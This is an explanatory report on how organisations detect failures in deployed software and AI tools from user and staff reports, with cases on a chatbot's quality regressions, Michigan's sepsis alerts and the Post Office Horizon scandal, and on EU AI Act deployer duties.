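|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the product less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug then repeated at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

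At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems users had reported. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment running only inside the company, made the deletion bug hard to see. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get. The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation. Anthropic says it was able to find the causes because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

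Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company thought this trade-off worthwhile, but many users disagreed. A better test would not have settled the disagreement, because the company and those users wanted different things from the tool.

Companies are more likely to publish accounts like these when the complaints turn out to be justified, so these cases can't show what proportion of complaints are right. The evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that users can become less satisfied with a model even when it hasn't changed.

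### Nurses and the sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital already had a committee that governed its clinical AI tools and had the power to switch the model off. The hospital's researchers later found that this version's accuracy was poor.

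Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
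| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, and alerts had also increased outside Michigan. Karandeep Singh, the committee's head, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the nurses' reports were the main reason for doing the study.

It is less clear that the alerts had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), which Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts "spurious" and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But counting the alerts did not test their accuracy, and Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

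The decision to pause was still defensible. Nurses who can't respond to every alert may miss the important ones, even if every alert is accurate. The committee could see that the ward was unable to use the model as intended, even without an estimate of its accuracy. The pause may also have deprived some patients of an early warning, and neither publication measures that effect.

### Disbelief at the Post Office

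Horizon is the accounting system, built by Fujitsu, that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It does not use AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office commonly required the subpostmaster, the person running the branch, to pay the difference. It prosecuted some subpostmasters for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

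For two decades, subpostmasters had shortfalls they could not explain, according to Computer Weekly, which first reported some of their stories in 2009. Some suspected Horizon, but the Post Office always denied that Horizon was to blame. One subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, contacted the helpline many times and kept her own paper records to work out where the shortfalls came from. A judgment in the *Post Office Group Litigation* calls her "a careful and honest witness".

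*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, December 2019) found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Marshall (2020), in *Denialism*, quotes the judge's description of the Post Office's position as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* counts about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 people had received a total of about £1.7 billion in Horizon compensation by the end of September 2026.

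The Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to reject reports that those figures were wrong. The figures could not settle the question, because a fault in Horizon would have produced the same shortfall on the screen. Paper records like Mrs Stubbs's were a more independent check.

A single unexplained shortfall could have come from theft, carelessness or a software fault. Repeated reports from unconnected branches were much stronger evidence of a fault, but only to someone who saw them together. *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by Freeths, the law firm that represented the claimants, argues that large organisations often have the information they need but fail to get it to decision-makers in a way that prompts action.

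Freeths also observes that the Post Office gained millions of pounds from the repayments and did not question them. Errors that save an organisation money, such as an insurer's wrongly refused claims, are easy to overlook. Railton, writing as the Post Office's chair in *We apologise unreservedly*, admits that it "did not listen to postmasters". Listening required an investigation that could have found Horizon at fault, though the Post Office did not have to accept every explanation, since some shortfalls had other causes.

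### Why staff do not report

A handler with twelve minutes per claim has little time to fill in a form. The insurer can reduce the work with a button that saves the input, output, version and time, so the handler types only the expected answer.

Fear of blame can be a stronger deterrent. A subpostmaster who reported a shortfall risked a demand for the money. At the insurer, a handler who approved a payment because of a wrong summary would have to admit this when reporting the error. In US aviation, NASA runs a reporting system that reduces this fear. If pilots report an unintentional violation to it within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. An employer could likewise promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report.

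Staff may also stop reporting if they never hear what happened after they reported a problem. In a survey of doctors and nurses in South Australia, published by Sue Evans and colleagues in 2006, lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting incidents, cited by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. Finlayson and colleagues recommend telling clinicians that someone has noted their concern and, where appropriate, acted on it. They also suggest that clinicians report changes in their own work, such as new forms, unfamiliar groups of patients or new treatments. Staff can often notice such changes before they cause the tool to make errors.

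False alarms are unavoidable if reporting is easy, so the first investigation should be quick. The quality lead could begin with 20 suspect files, which take just over three hours to read, and continue only if at least two of the summaries are wrong. This would detect an error rate of 18% about nine times in ten. If the rate were still the usual 2%, the lead would continue needlessly only about 6% of the time. A handler whose report is mistaken should still get an answer and some thanks, because staff may otherwise stop reporting problems.

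### What incident systems record about AI

Hospitals have long asked staff to report events that harmed patients or could have done so. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients experienced. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. An AI error that a doctor corrects in time may seem even less worth reporting.

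Reports often lack the information needed to identify an AI failure. In a 2024 study, Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, but another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A form that asks for the tool's version and the expected answer would help provide the missing information.

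The FDA's reports come mostly from manufacturers, so they are limited evidence of what staff notice. In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports on such devices and found that most problems concerned the data that reached the device, such as poor images. Problems with how people used the devices were much rarer, but about four times as likely to cause harm. Staff should therefore report misunderstandings of a tool as well as wrong outputs.

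None of these studies can give an error rate for AI tools, because nobody knows how often people used the devices or how many failures went unreported. Organisations also learn little from one another's failures. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring, and note repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

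The EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations that use "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring, deciding who gets public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The duties would apply to the hypothetical bank's loan-default model if it assessed people in the EU, but probably not to a summariser for property claims.

Article 26 requires deployers to:

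- follow the provider's instructions for use, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, meaning the company that developed it or sells it under its own name;
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay;
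- report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

A deployer must suspend the tool when it has reason to think there may be a risk, so it should not wait for statistical proof if a credible staff report suggests serious harm. But the Act sets no error rate at which a deployer must stop, and an ordinary decline in quality may not endanger anyone's safety or rights, so deployers still need their own thresholds. They may also need to keep logs for longer than six months, because a customer can dispute a decision long after that. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

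These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
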